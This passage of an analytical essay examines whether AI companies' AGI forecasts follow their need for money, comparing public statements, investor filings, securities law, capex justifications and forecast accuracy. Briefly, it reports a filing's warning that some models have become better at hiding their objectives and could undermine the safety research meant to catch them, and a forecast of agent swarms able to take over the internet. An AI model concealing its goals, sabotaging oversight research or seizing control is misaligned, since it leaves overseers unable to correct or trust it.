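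Amodei is far more optimistic, expecting trillions of dollars in industry revenue before 2030. If he is right, companies could easily pay for every commitment in the tables above. Anthropic, which he runs, was nine months from selling shares to the public when he made the forecast. Hammond predicts how much companies will spend, partly by comparison with earlier building booms, so the figures provide little evidence about whether the spending will pay off. Goldman Sachs later became one of the two banks leading Anthropic's share sale, though Hammond also warned in the note that share prices would become more volatile and questioned how long profits would last.

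David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, doubts that more computing power will be enough to reach AGI. If AGI needs a fundamentally different approach, he told Milmo, scaling up current models is "like trying to reach the moon by building taller ladders". He expected losses to spread through several debt markets if AGI came late. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns about its dangers, also thought that progress could stall and cause a crash, but considered this less likely than continued progress. Neither has shares to sell in a public offering, although both have public reputations tied to their views. Their argument matters most for spending that depends on AGI, and much less for a lab that can sustain itself on ordinary growth.

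Seven months after Cahn's essay, his firm, Sequoia, was one of four that led a $65 billion investment in Anthropic, according to Anthropic (2026). Sequoia stands to gain if investors believe in AI, which makes his scepticism more credible. But it also backs start-ups that buy compute, and Cahn expected their margins to improve as new data centres opened. If the hyperscalers build too much, they may lose money while Sequoia's start-ups get cheaper compute.

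Some of Cahn's critics accept that AGI is necessary and think it is worth the price. Replying to an earlier essay, Maurice (2024) argued in *"AI's $600B Question" and AGI's $34T Answer*, published by the AI start-up Atla, that AGI's transformative value made the bet rational. But AGI could create enormous value without repaying the people who financed today's data centres. Sergey points out in *Will all this AI investment pay off?* that for AGI to repay investors, someone has to build it, the builder has to be a company spending money today, investors have to pick that company, and AGI has to arrive soon enough. Even if each condition had a 70% chance of being met once the previous ones had been, an investor's chance of being repaid by AGI would be only about 24%.

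## What do AI companies tell investors, and what do they tell the public?

In 2025 and 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic named years for very capable AI in livestreams, essays and interviews, while what we know of their investor documents deals mainly with revenue, cash and risk. Securities law explains a good part of this difference, because a company can owe investors billions of dollars for a misleading statement in its prospectus, the document that offers them its shares. Investors also hear the public forecasts, so leaving a date out of the prospectus doesn't hide it from them. Still, if AI companies exaggerate to raise money, they should give investors the earliest dates, and most of the evidence from these years suggests they don't.

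### OpenAI's livestream and its investor presentations

In a public livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company aimed to have an AI system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026. By March 2028, it aimed to have a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. In the same livestream, Altman put the total for some 30 gigawatts of compute at about $1.4 trillion.

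Altman connected the research goals and the spending in a post on X. He wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, and that OpenAI was comfortable with the $1.4 trillion because it expected its models' abilities and its revenue to grow. He eventually wanted to add a gigawatt every week, at about $20 billion each. That would cost about $1 trillion a year, even at less than half the cost per gigawatt of OpenAI's existing plans. Altman said he would need more confidence in future models and revenue before going that far.

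"We may totally fail at this goal," Altman added about the automated researcher, explaining that the public deserved to know about it because the possible effects were so large. A goal is weaker than a forecast, since a research team may choose a date it has only a 30% chance of meeting to make everyone hurry. Altman gave no odds, so a listener could easily mistake the March 2028 target for OpenAI's best guess.

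Inside knowledge could explain the dates, but Altman said OpenAI had no complete internal system much more advanced than its public ones, The Decoder reports. He said the company did have prototypes and separate components in testing. OpenAI's researchers could also have seen promising trends in their experiments.

OpenAI gave investors more financial detail than it gave the public. The July 2026 presentation that Stan described contained a revenue forecast of $350 billion for 2030, and OpenAI expected by then to have spent $278 billion more than it took in over five years. Altman had written publicly in November 2025 that he expected revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. The two revenue forecasts are consistent, but OpenAI also told investors how much it expected to lose.

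The reported contents of the presentation include no date for AGI or the automated researcher. This is only weak evidence that investors didn't hear one, because journalists are more likely to report a new financial figure than a goal OpenAI had already announced. OpenAI's executives could also have discussed dates in the meeting.

OpenAI has mentioned AGI to investors before. It used to warn investors in its for-profit arm to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. OpenAI didn't say when that might happen, and in practice it was telling investors that they might get nothing back.

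A company can also drop a public plan more easily than one in a prospectus. In the livestream, Altman repeated that OpenAI had no plans for a business model based on advertising. In January 2026, less than three months later, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. If OpenAI had been selling shares through a prospectus at the time, it would probably have had to amend the document.

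### Anthropic's predictions and its prospectus

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and means much the same thing by it as by his "country of geniuses". He introduced "powerful AI" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and returned to it in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He made his most alarming recent prediction, about AI agents, in September 2026. Ortutay (2026) discusses it alongside Anthropic's S-1 in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

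| Date | Audience | Prediction | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Readers of the first essay | Powerful AI could come as early as 2026 | It could take much longer |
| March 2025 | US government | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | An expectation, without odds |
| January 2026 | Readers of the second essay | Powerful AI could be one to two years away | It could be considerably further off |
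| February 2026 | Patel's listeners | Even odds of a "country of geniuses" in one to three years | Trillions in revenue could take up to five years more |
| September 2026 | General public | Within 6 to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | A possible danger, not an expected event |

The firmest date appeared in Anthropic's submission to the government, which also asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Anthropic thus had reason to want officials to act quickly. An early forecast can help a company get electricity and favourable policy as well as money.

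The S-1 is much vaguer about when powerful AI will arrive. In their letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote, "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," a grand claim with no timeline. None of the ten main takeaways Mowshowitz lists from the filing is a date for powerful AI.

Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That research includes safety research, so a misbehaving model could damage the work meant to detect its misbehavior. Anthropic added that some models had become better at hiding their objectives, so it might become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

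Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules, sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Rijo reports that in an amendment on November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In the next amendment, on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, and that it based this judgement on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

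In its prospectus, Anthropic made the bold forecast that AI would transform AI research very soon, which is close to what Amodei has been telling podcast audiences. But Anthropic presented this to investors as a danger, because progress might outrun its "ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (quoted by Ortutay), and that could harm the business.

Amodei has described rapid progress to other audiences in quite different tones. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called it a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down. In the video for the roadshow, the presentations a company gives to investors before it sells shares, he spoke of "an age of miracles" if "we do this right". He also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above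 planned range* (2026).

Anthropic was more guarded about revenue in the prospectus than Amodei had been in public. "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time," the company wrote, in a passage that Kahn quotes. In February, Amodei had said it was hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions of dollars before 2030.

These statements are compatible. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% from a year earlier, and even at a tenth of that growth rate, revenue would more than double in a year. A company growing that fast is almost certain to slow down, so an investor can learn very little about 2030 from the warning.

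Anthropic's warnings about compute are more informative. It admitted it had underestimated its needs before, and said it could now overestimate them and be left paying for equipment it hardly uses. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that failing to meet some obligations could put Anthropic in default on others, which would force it to repay debt early and might cut off its access to compute. Amodei had made the same point about bankruptcy to Patel in February, but he was describing a hypothetical lab, whereas the prospectus concerns Anthropic's own contracts.

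Readers of Anthropic's filing disagree about whether the company exaggerated the dangers or played them down. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Ortutay found that they fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

The filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" looks extreme compared with the filings of ordinary companies, which contain no such warning. But it looks mild next to the estimate of the chief executive, Amodei, who has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The risk factor that Nolan quotes contains no number, so an investor could read it without realising that the chief executive thinks the catastrophe is that likely.

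### What the law does to a forecast

US law makes a company more cautious in a prospectus than in almost any other public statement. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contains an important falsehood or is misleading because it leaves something out. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

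Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and priced them at $83 each the next day. If a statement proved misleading and the price fell to $50, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $27 billion in total. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that the shares fell for some other reason.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't check the forecasts. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

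In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court decided that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't untrue just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Anthropic could therefore have written that it expected powerful AI by 2027, provided it believed this. But leaving out the date is simpler, because if some of its researchers had internal evidence for 2032, the lawyers would have had to decide how much of that to disclose as well.

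Listed companies have more freedom. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements. It protects a company from private lawsuits if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and named the important factors that could make it wrong, or if the investors who sue can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The SEC can still bring its own case.

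Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour, so Anthropic couldn't use it for the S-1. OpenAI can't use it either, because it covers only companies that already report to the SEC. Both can rely on an older doctrine, under which a court may find that a forecast wasn't misleading because specific warnings accompanied it. Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors are useful for that defence, so the decision to include so many warnings is weak evidence of what its leaders privately believe about the end of the world.

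Other rules apply before the sale. On June 1, when it confidentially submitted its draft filing, Anthropic published a two-paragraph notice that gave no price or number of shares. Anthropic cited Rule 135, which lets a company announce an offering if it gives only a few basic facts. A company in this position can keep publishing routine factual information for its customers, but the exemption that allows this covers forecasts only if the company already reports to the SEC.

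Publicly predicting Anthropic's 2028 revenue would have been risky that summer because regulators could have treated the prediction as an attempt to sell the shares early. Amodei's September warning was safer because it was about what AI might do. The rules therefore discourage revenue forecasts much more than capability forecasts, which is unfortunate for outsiders because revenue is easier to check.

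Vague statements are also legally safer. Courts generally treat broad optimism, such as "an age of miracles", as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A promise of $300 billion in revenue in 2028 would be specific enough to sue over. A date for AGI falls between the two, because the company could dispute the definition of AGI. The cheap-talk model also predicts vague messages, but for a different reason, so we can't tell from vagueness alone whether a company is worried about lawsuits or trying to keep investors hopeful.

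Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against fraud, applies to any statement made in connection with the purchase or sale of shares, including one made on a podcast, but investors have to show that the speaker lied or was reckless. Investors in a private company usually also have to show that they relied on the statement. Once shares trade on a large exchange, courts can presume that the price reflected the company's public statements, so investors can sue without having heard the podcast.

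Anthropic has been in that position since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. It can also use the safe harbour for forecasts made since then, but to get full protection, a speaker has to say that they are forecasts and refer listeners to a written list of risks. If Amodei now becomes vaguer in interviews, the reason may be legal advice rather than a change in his timelines.

Enforcement over false AI claims has mostly concerned products that didn't do what their makers said. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines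 did it by hand.

Investigators can check whether an app works, but they can't yet check a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2028. They would need evidence that the speaker didn't believe it, such as a private message giving 2035. In June 2025, shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had misled them about how soon it could add advanced AI features to Siri, its voice assistant. That case is closer to a dispute about timelines, but Apple had described particular features and a particular product.

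### How the hyperscalers justify their capex

Fear of lawsuits does not seem to be the only reason companies leave AGI out of investor documents. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already have the safe harbour, and each begins its quarterly earnings calls with the legal warnings that the safe harbour requires. Yet when they explained their spending for the coming year on calls between October 2025 and February 2026, most of them talked about customers who were already waiting rather than AGI.

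In February, Jassy defended Amazon's $200 billion budget by saying the company was earning money from new capacity as fast as it could install it. Alphabet reported $240 billion of cloud services that customers had signed for but not yet received, and said it was still short of capacity. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, also said on the company's January call that demand exceeded supply, and Microsoft reported $625 billion of contracted future revenue.

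OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted revenue, or some $280 billion. Microsoft can treat this as present demand because OpenAI has signed the contracts, but OpenAI signed them because of what it expects from its future models and revenue. Microsoft can therefore justify its capex without mentioning AGI, even though much of its contracted revenue depends on a lab whose leaders often talk about AGI. Amazon and Alphabet have the same problem with Anthropic, a large customer of both.

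Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made a different argument on a call in July 2024. "The risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting," he said, because Alphabet could find other uses for any spare equipment. Under the newsvendor rule, that difference in risk can justify a large order even if a boom is fairly unlikely. The argument is reasonable for Alphabet, which has older businesses, but it would be dangerous for an AI lab to rely on it.

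Only Meta openly cited superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to justify its spending. On the October 2025 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta should build capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the computers to improve its advertising and social networks. In the worst case, it would stop building for a while, until it needed all the capacity it already had. He gave no date for superintelligence, and the plan can work without one as long as Meta's older business can use the equipment.

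Meta may have talked about superintelligence because, unlike the other three companies, it didn't have a large cloud business with a queue of customers to justify its spending. Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, so he can annoy shareholders with less risk to his job than Jassy or Pichai. Whatever Meta's reasons, executives who have paying customers seem to prefer citing them over AGI as a reason for spending, even when the law would let them cite both.

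### Who hears the earlier dates

AI companies give the public more dates than they give readers of a prospectus, and the firmest date went to the US government. Anthropic's statements to the public and to investors differ mostly in how cautious they are. Amodei gives the public years and odds, while Anthropic told buyers of its shares that AI was about to accelerate its own development and that this could go badly. Both statements could come from the same forecast. OpenAI's statements also differ somewhat in content, since it gave the public dates for its research and gave investors projected losses, but we know too little about what it tells investors to be sure.

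This counts against the idea that companies save their boldest forecasts for investors. They may still make bold public forecasts partly because investors are listening. Altman announced the research goals and the $1.4 trillion in one livestream, which any lender could watch, and this carried much less legal risk than putting the dates for those goals in a prospectus. Public predictions also reach the recruits, suppliers and officials whose help a lab needs.

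Private fundraising would be a better place to look, because Section 11 doesn't apply to it and the documents normally stay secret. But TechCrunch obtained a leaked pitch document that Anthropic used in early 2023 to seek billions of dollars from private investors. In it, Anthropic said that its future models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later.

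Those investors did get an exciting forecast with a date. A single document from 2023 can't show how often labs make such claims in private, but it suggests that the kind of document matters more than whether its readers have money to invest. By October 2026, Anthropic was writing for a public offering, and on Mowshowitz's reading it still warned investors that it could lose to its rivals, which suggests that no company was yet too far ahead to catch.

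## Do company forecasts follow the need for money, or the evidence?

In its 2023 pitch, Anthropic made a bold forecast to people it wanted money from. We can't observe what it would have said if it hadn't needed money, but we should see different signs depending on whether the need for money or the evidence drove the forecast.

If the need for money drives forecasts, leaders should predict earlier dates as funding rounds approach, and labs that depend on investors should predict earlier dates than Google does. If inside knowledge drives them, labs should be more accurate than outsiders. If leaders are sincerely optimistic, their predicted dates should still be too early after the money has arrived. If investors picked leaders for their optimism, those leaders should have held their views before they had anything to sell.

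### Forecasts beside funding rounds

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes forecasts by Amodei, Musk and Altman. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection on the forum LessWrong, includes another forecast by Musk. The table lists these and other well-known forecasts beside a large financing deal from around the same time.

| Date | Speaker | Forecast | Financing |
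|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Amodei | AI like a well-educated person in two to three years | Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion seven weeks later |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion nine days later |
| December 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | xAI raised $6 billion the same month |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI probably before Donald Trump leaves office in January 2029 | OpenAI and partners announced a $500 billion data-centre plan later that month |
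| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything by 2026 or 2027 | Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March |
| June 2025 | Musk | Superintelligence in 2025 or, "for sure", 2026 | xAI raised $10 billion in debt and shares within weeks |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | None, since Alphabet funds Google DeepMind |
| January 2026 | Musk | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2026 or in 2027 | xAI had raised $20 billion earlier that month |
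| February 2026 | Amodei | Even odds of a "country of geniuses" in one to three years | Anthropic announced a $30 billion round the same week |
| February 2026 | Altman | No timeline, but a "near term thing" | OpenAI announced $110 billion the same day |

All nine statements by Altman, Amodei and Musk came within two months of a deal, but this is weak evidence that their forecasts follow the need for money. These companies raise money so often that almost any statement would fall that close to a deal. In 2026, Anthropic announced large deals in February, April and May and sold shares to the public in November. If a company makes such an announcement every four months, every day of the year falls within two months of one, and half of all days fall in the two months before one.

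Good results also tend to come just before fundraising. In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model much better at difficult reasoning than its earlier ones. Altman's forecast about Trump's term came two weeks later, and the data-centre plan about two weeks after that. Either o3's results or the data-centre plan could explain the forecast.

A reader commenting on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article from March 2025, pointed out that Amodei had put something like AGI two to three years away in August 2023 and was still doing so 20 months later. The reader called this suspicious, and a lab that always needs money would benefit if success kept seeming about that far away. But in 2023 Amodei was describing a model that would seem like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation, and by 2025 he meant AI that was better than almost everyone at almost everything. An honest forecaster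 might also give the same waiting time for a harder target if AI had improved in between.

Musk's forecasts are harder to defend. Between December 2024 and January 2026, his date for AI smarter than any person slipped by one to two years, while his definition stayed much the same. But dates can slip without any financial motive. Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon", where forecasters tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they make the forecast, although the evidence comes from a small set of predictions.

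Altman refused to give a timeline in February 2026, when OpenAI made its largest funding announcement to date. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the money hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because investors had already agreed to the deal, and a bold forecast would have been more useful a month earlier.

### Google and the labs that need investors

Google DeepMind can spend Alphabet's profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade outside investors to fund them every few months. DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, has also been more cautious than the other three leaders. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, while Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away.

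But Hassabis held much the same view when he did need investors. He has said that when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, they thought of AGI as a 20-year project. DeepMind raised money from venture capitalists on that basis, and Google bought it in 2014. His date has stayed close to 2030 whether or not he needed investors, which fits selection or sincere belief better than a response to funding.

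Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, is an even clearer case. In 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast unchanged, with a mean date of 2028 for human-level AI. In 2023, he still gave an even chance of AGI by 2028. His forecast is a few years earlier than Hassabis's, although both work for the same company and have the same source of money.

The other companies' forecasts don't closely follow their need for money either. OpenAI loses far more than Anthropic, but its chief executive has named later dates than Anthropic's has. Meta pays for AI out of its advertising business, yet Mark Zuckerberg predicted in 2025 that AI would write most of the code for some of its internal AI projects within 12 to 18 months, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. This comparison covers only a few companies, and their leaders differ in temperament as well as funding. Musk, for example,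 has been predicting fully self-driving Teslas since long before he founded an AI lab.

Alphabet's finances are changing, however. It borrowed more than $20 billion on the bond market in February 2026, and S&P expects its capex to exceed the cash its businesses bring in this year and next. If the need for money leads companies to forecast earlier dates, Hassabis's forecasts should begin to move earlier too, by more than new results can explain.

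### Staff, former staff and outsiders

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) published the results in *The AI expectations gap* ten days before the company's S-1 became public. Further figures come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Question | Anthropic staff | US adults |
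|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my job by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of my working hours that AI could cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers |
| AI already cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

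Anthropic asked its staff about the future of AI at a time when they had a great deal to gain if investors shared their optimism. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei had worried about AI workers putting money before the company's mission, and that Anthropic was asking job candidates what they would do if its shares fell to zero.

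Yet the survey doesn't show that their shares caused the gap. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and they saw much the same connection between AI doing more of a person's own work and higher unemployment. Sacher and colleagues therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in how they think the economy works. In the researchers' breakdown of the gap in implied growth, beliefs about how much time AI saves accounted for the largest part.

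Anthropic's staff have an unusual experience of AI. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that AI agents at the company work six times as many hours as its employees do. Someone who sees this every day might expect rapid progress even if they owned no shares. But Anthropic also attracts applicants who already expected rapid progress. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, and few people would have joined its early staff if they thought AI was a fad.

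Forecasts from former employees help a little to answer this question, because some of them have less to gain from pleasing investors. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. A year after leaving, he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people in 2027, so his early forecast evidently didn't depend on pleasing OpenAI's investors. But people who have worked inside a lab can disagree as much as outsiders do. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, said in October 2025, after leaving, that AGI was still about ten years away.

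Academics generally expect AGI much later. The 2047 estimate cited earlier comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, expected it even later. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The median superforecaster gave 2081 as the date by which AGI was as likely as not.

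Superforecasters have since caught up with the academics, but both groups still expect AGI about two decades later than the labs do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, gives median dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Its definition of AGI is demanding, requiring a commercial system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their valuable tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

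The 2022 tournament used a different definition, so the 34-year shift is only a rough measure. Still, the shift is hard to explain by a need for money, because superforecasters don't have to fund data centres. Either they responded to the evidence or they followed the same fashion as everyone else.

### Which forecasts have been most accurate

The writer Benjamin Todd made formal predictions in August 2025 as a member of the same institute's forecasting panel. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared those predictions, an earlier article and other people's forecasts with 18 months of actual progress.

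| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
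| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd says things they expected in six months happened "in six to 18".

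The maths result was the largest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems. Spread evenly over 15 years, a 60% chance is only 4 percentage points a year, and OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems in September 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts fell "far short" of lab leaders' warnings about superintelligence, according to the same report. On mathematics, the leaders' general expectation of rapid progress was much closer to the truth than the panel's forecast.

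This is good evidence for inside knowledge, or at least against the idea that company forecasts are mostly sales talk. But the six measures aren't independent tests. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters who expected a return to the slower trend would have been wrong on nearly all of them. Todd gives that as the main reason for the errors in his earlier forecasts. Anyone who was consistently optimistic about AI would have done well in this period, even without access to a lab's unpublished results.

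*AI 2027* is a useful comparison because Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't run an AI lab. By Todd's account, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in the scenario, so something it placed 12 months ahead took about 13 to 17 months. Its forecasts were therefore at least as accurate as those of the company leaders. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, an error that someone trying to attract investors would be unlikely to make. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

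Forecasts that depend on AI adoption have been less accurate. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading labs by the end of 2026 may be too high. However, most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

Company leaders score much worse under a stricter method. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" predictions about AI and marks each one as a hit or a miss. By August 15, it had settled five of its twelve forecasts, and only one had come true. Three of the four misses were by lab leaders: Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

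The two verdicts are compatible. If a leader says six months and the event takes nine, Todd counts the leader as slightly early and the ledger records a miss. The ledger also selects loud forecasts, which favours bold ones. It has to reduce qualified statements to a yes or no, such as Altman's that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Its method is better for judging a leader's literal words, and Todd's is better for comparing leaders with outsiders, whose forecasts were often years too late.

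In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* judged this "False in the relevant sense" because the number of lines is a poor measure of programming work. A reader replied that Amodei probably meant lines of code, but also mentioned an evaluation that found the claim false by that measure, even at Anthropic.

By its own account, OpenAI did better with its research intern. In October 2025, Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have one by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day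 worked by the company's researchers.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result. The number of days that agents work also measures effort more than results, since an agent can spend a day on something useless. OpenAI also reported less flattering figures. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning to agents. "Intern" describes such agents fairly well, but they are still far from the autonomous researcher OpenAI wants by March 2028.

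Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 is almost due. AI has matched or passed the best people in mathematics, but Anthropic's definition of powerful AI requires this in most fields of intellectual work. In February 2026, Amodei gave only even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years, so he was already less confident in the original date. He said this in the same week as a $30 billion funding round, when a need for money should have made him sound more confident.

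### What other companies do before selling shares

Finance researchers have studied thousands of share sales. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (2000), Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm compared what listed companies published before selling new shares with what similar companies that weren't selling any published. About six months before the sale, the sellers began to publish much more, especially news that managers can most freely choose to release. The increase was largest when existing shareholders were selling too.

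Companies that suddenly began disclosing more before a share sale saw their share prices rise, then fall further than other sellers' when they announced the sale. Their shares also did worse afterwards, which suggests that some of them had been hyping the stock. But Lang and Lundholm found no increase in forward-looking statements, which US securities law discourages before a sale.

For AI labs, this finding suggests tracking the amount of good news rather than the predicted date of AGI. Researchers could count each lab's discretionary announcements monthly and compare the months before a share sale with other months. Anthropic published its survey of optimistic staff shortly before its S-1, but one release can't show a pattern. The earlier finding also comes from a small sample of companies that already had listed shares. A private lab that raises money every few months may never have a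 period without an approaching sale to use for comparison.

In *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1998), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong studied more than 1,600 US companies that went public from 1980 to 1992. They estimated how much of each company's reported profit came from unusual accruals. These are accounting entries that record income before the cash arrives or delay recording costs. Over the next three years, shares in the quarter of companies with the most aggressive accounts returned about 20 percentage points less than shares in the most conservative quarter, apparently because investors had been too willing to believe the reported profits.

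Ray Ball and Lakshmanan Shivakumar disputed this interpretation in 2008. A growing company is owed more money by its customers, so ordinary growth can look like manipulation. They found that British companies reported more conservatively as they went public, probably because auditors, regulators and the press were watching them more closely.

Both studies concern the months around a sale, and neither covers predictions of a new technology. A company has more room to exaggerate when it predicts a date for AGI than when it reports revenue, because auditors can check only the revenue. The studies make it plausible that AI labs would present themselves favourably before a sale, but they don't show whether labs change their timelines.

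### Statements that are awkward for fundraising

Some statements by AI companies seem unlikely to help them raise money. In July 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, its economist Peter McCrory wrote that he did not think AI would noticeably raise unemployment over the following year. Fortune (2026) reports that he also saw no significant effect on the US labour market so far. This probably disappointed investors who hoped that AI would soon replace a large part of the workforce. McCrory also worked on the staff survey, so Anthropic published both a cautious view of the present and very high expectations for 2030.

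Even leaders of companies with enormous spending commitments have asked for slower development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs agreed on shared safety standards. A slowdown would mean OpenAI had to pay for its compute for longer before earning the revenue it expects, so a leader who cared only about money would have a good reason not to suggest one.

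The evidence isn't conclusive, because a company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down if nobody does. The call also signals to investors that the technology is powerful, and rules that bind every lab could protect the current leaders from newcomers. But the need for money can't explain such statements unless combined with some other motive.

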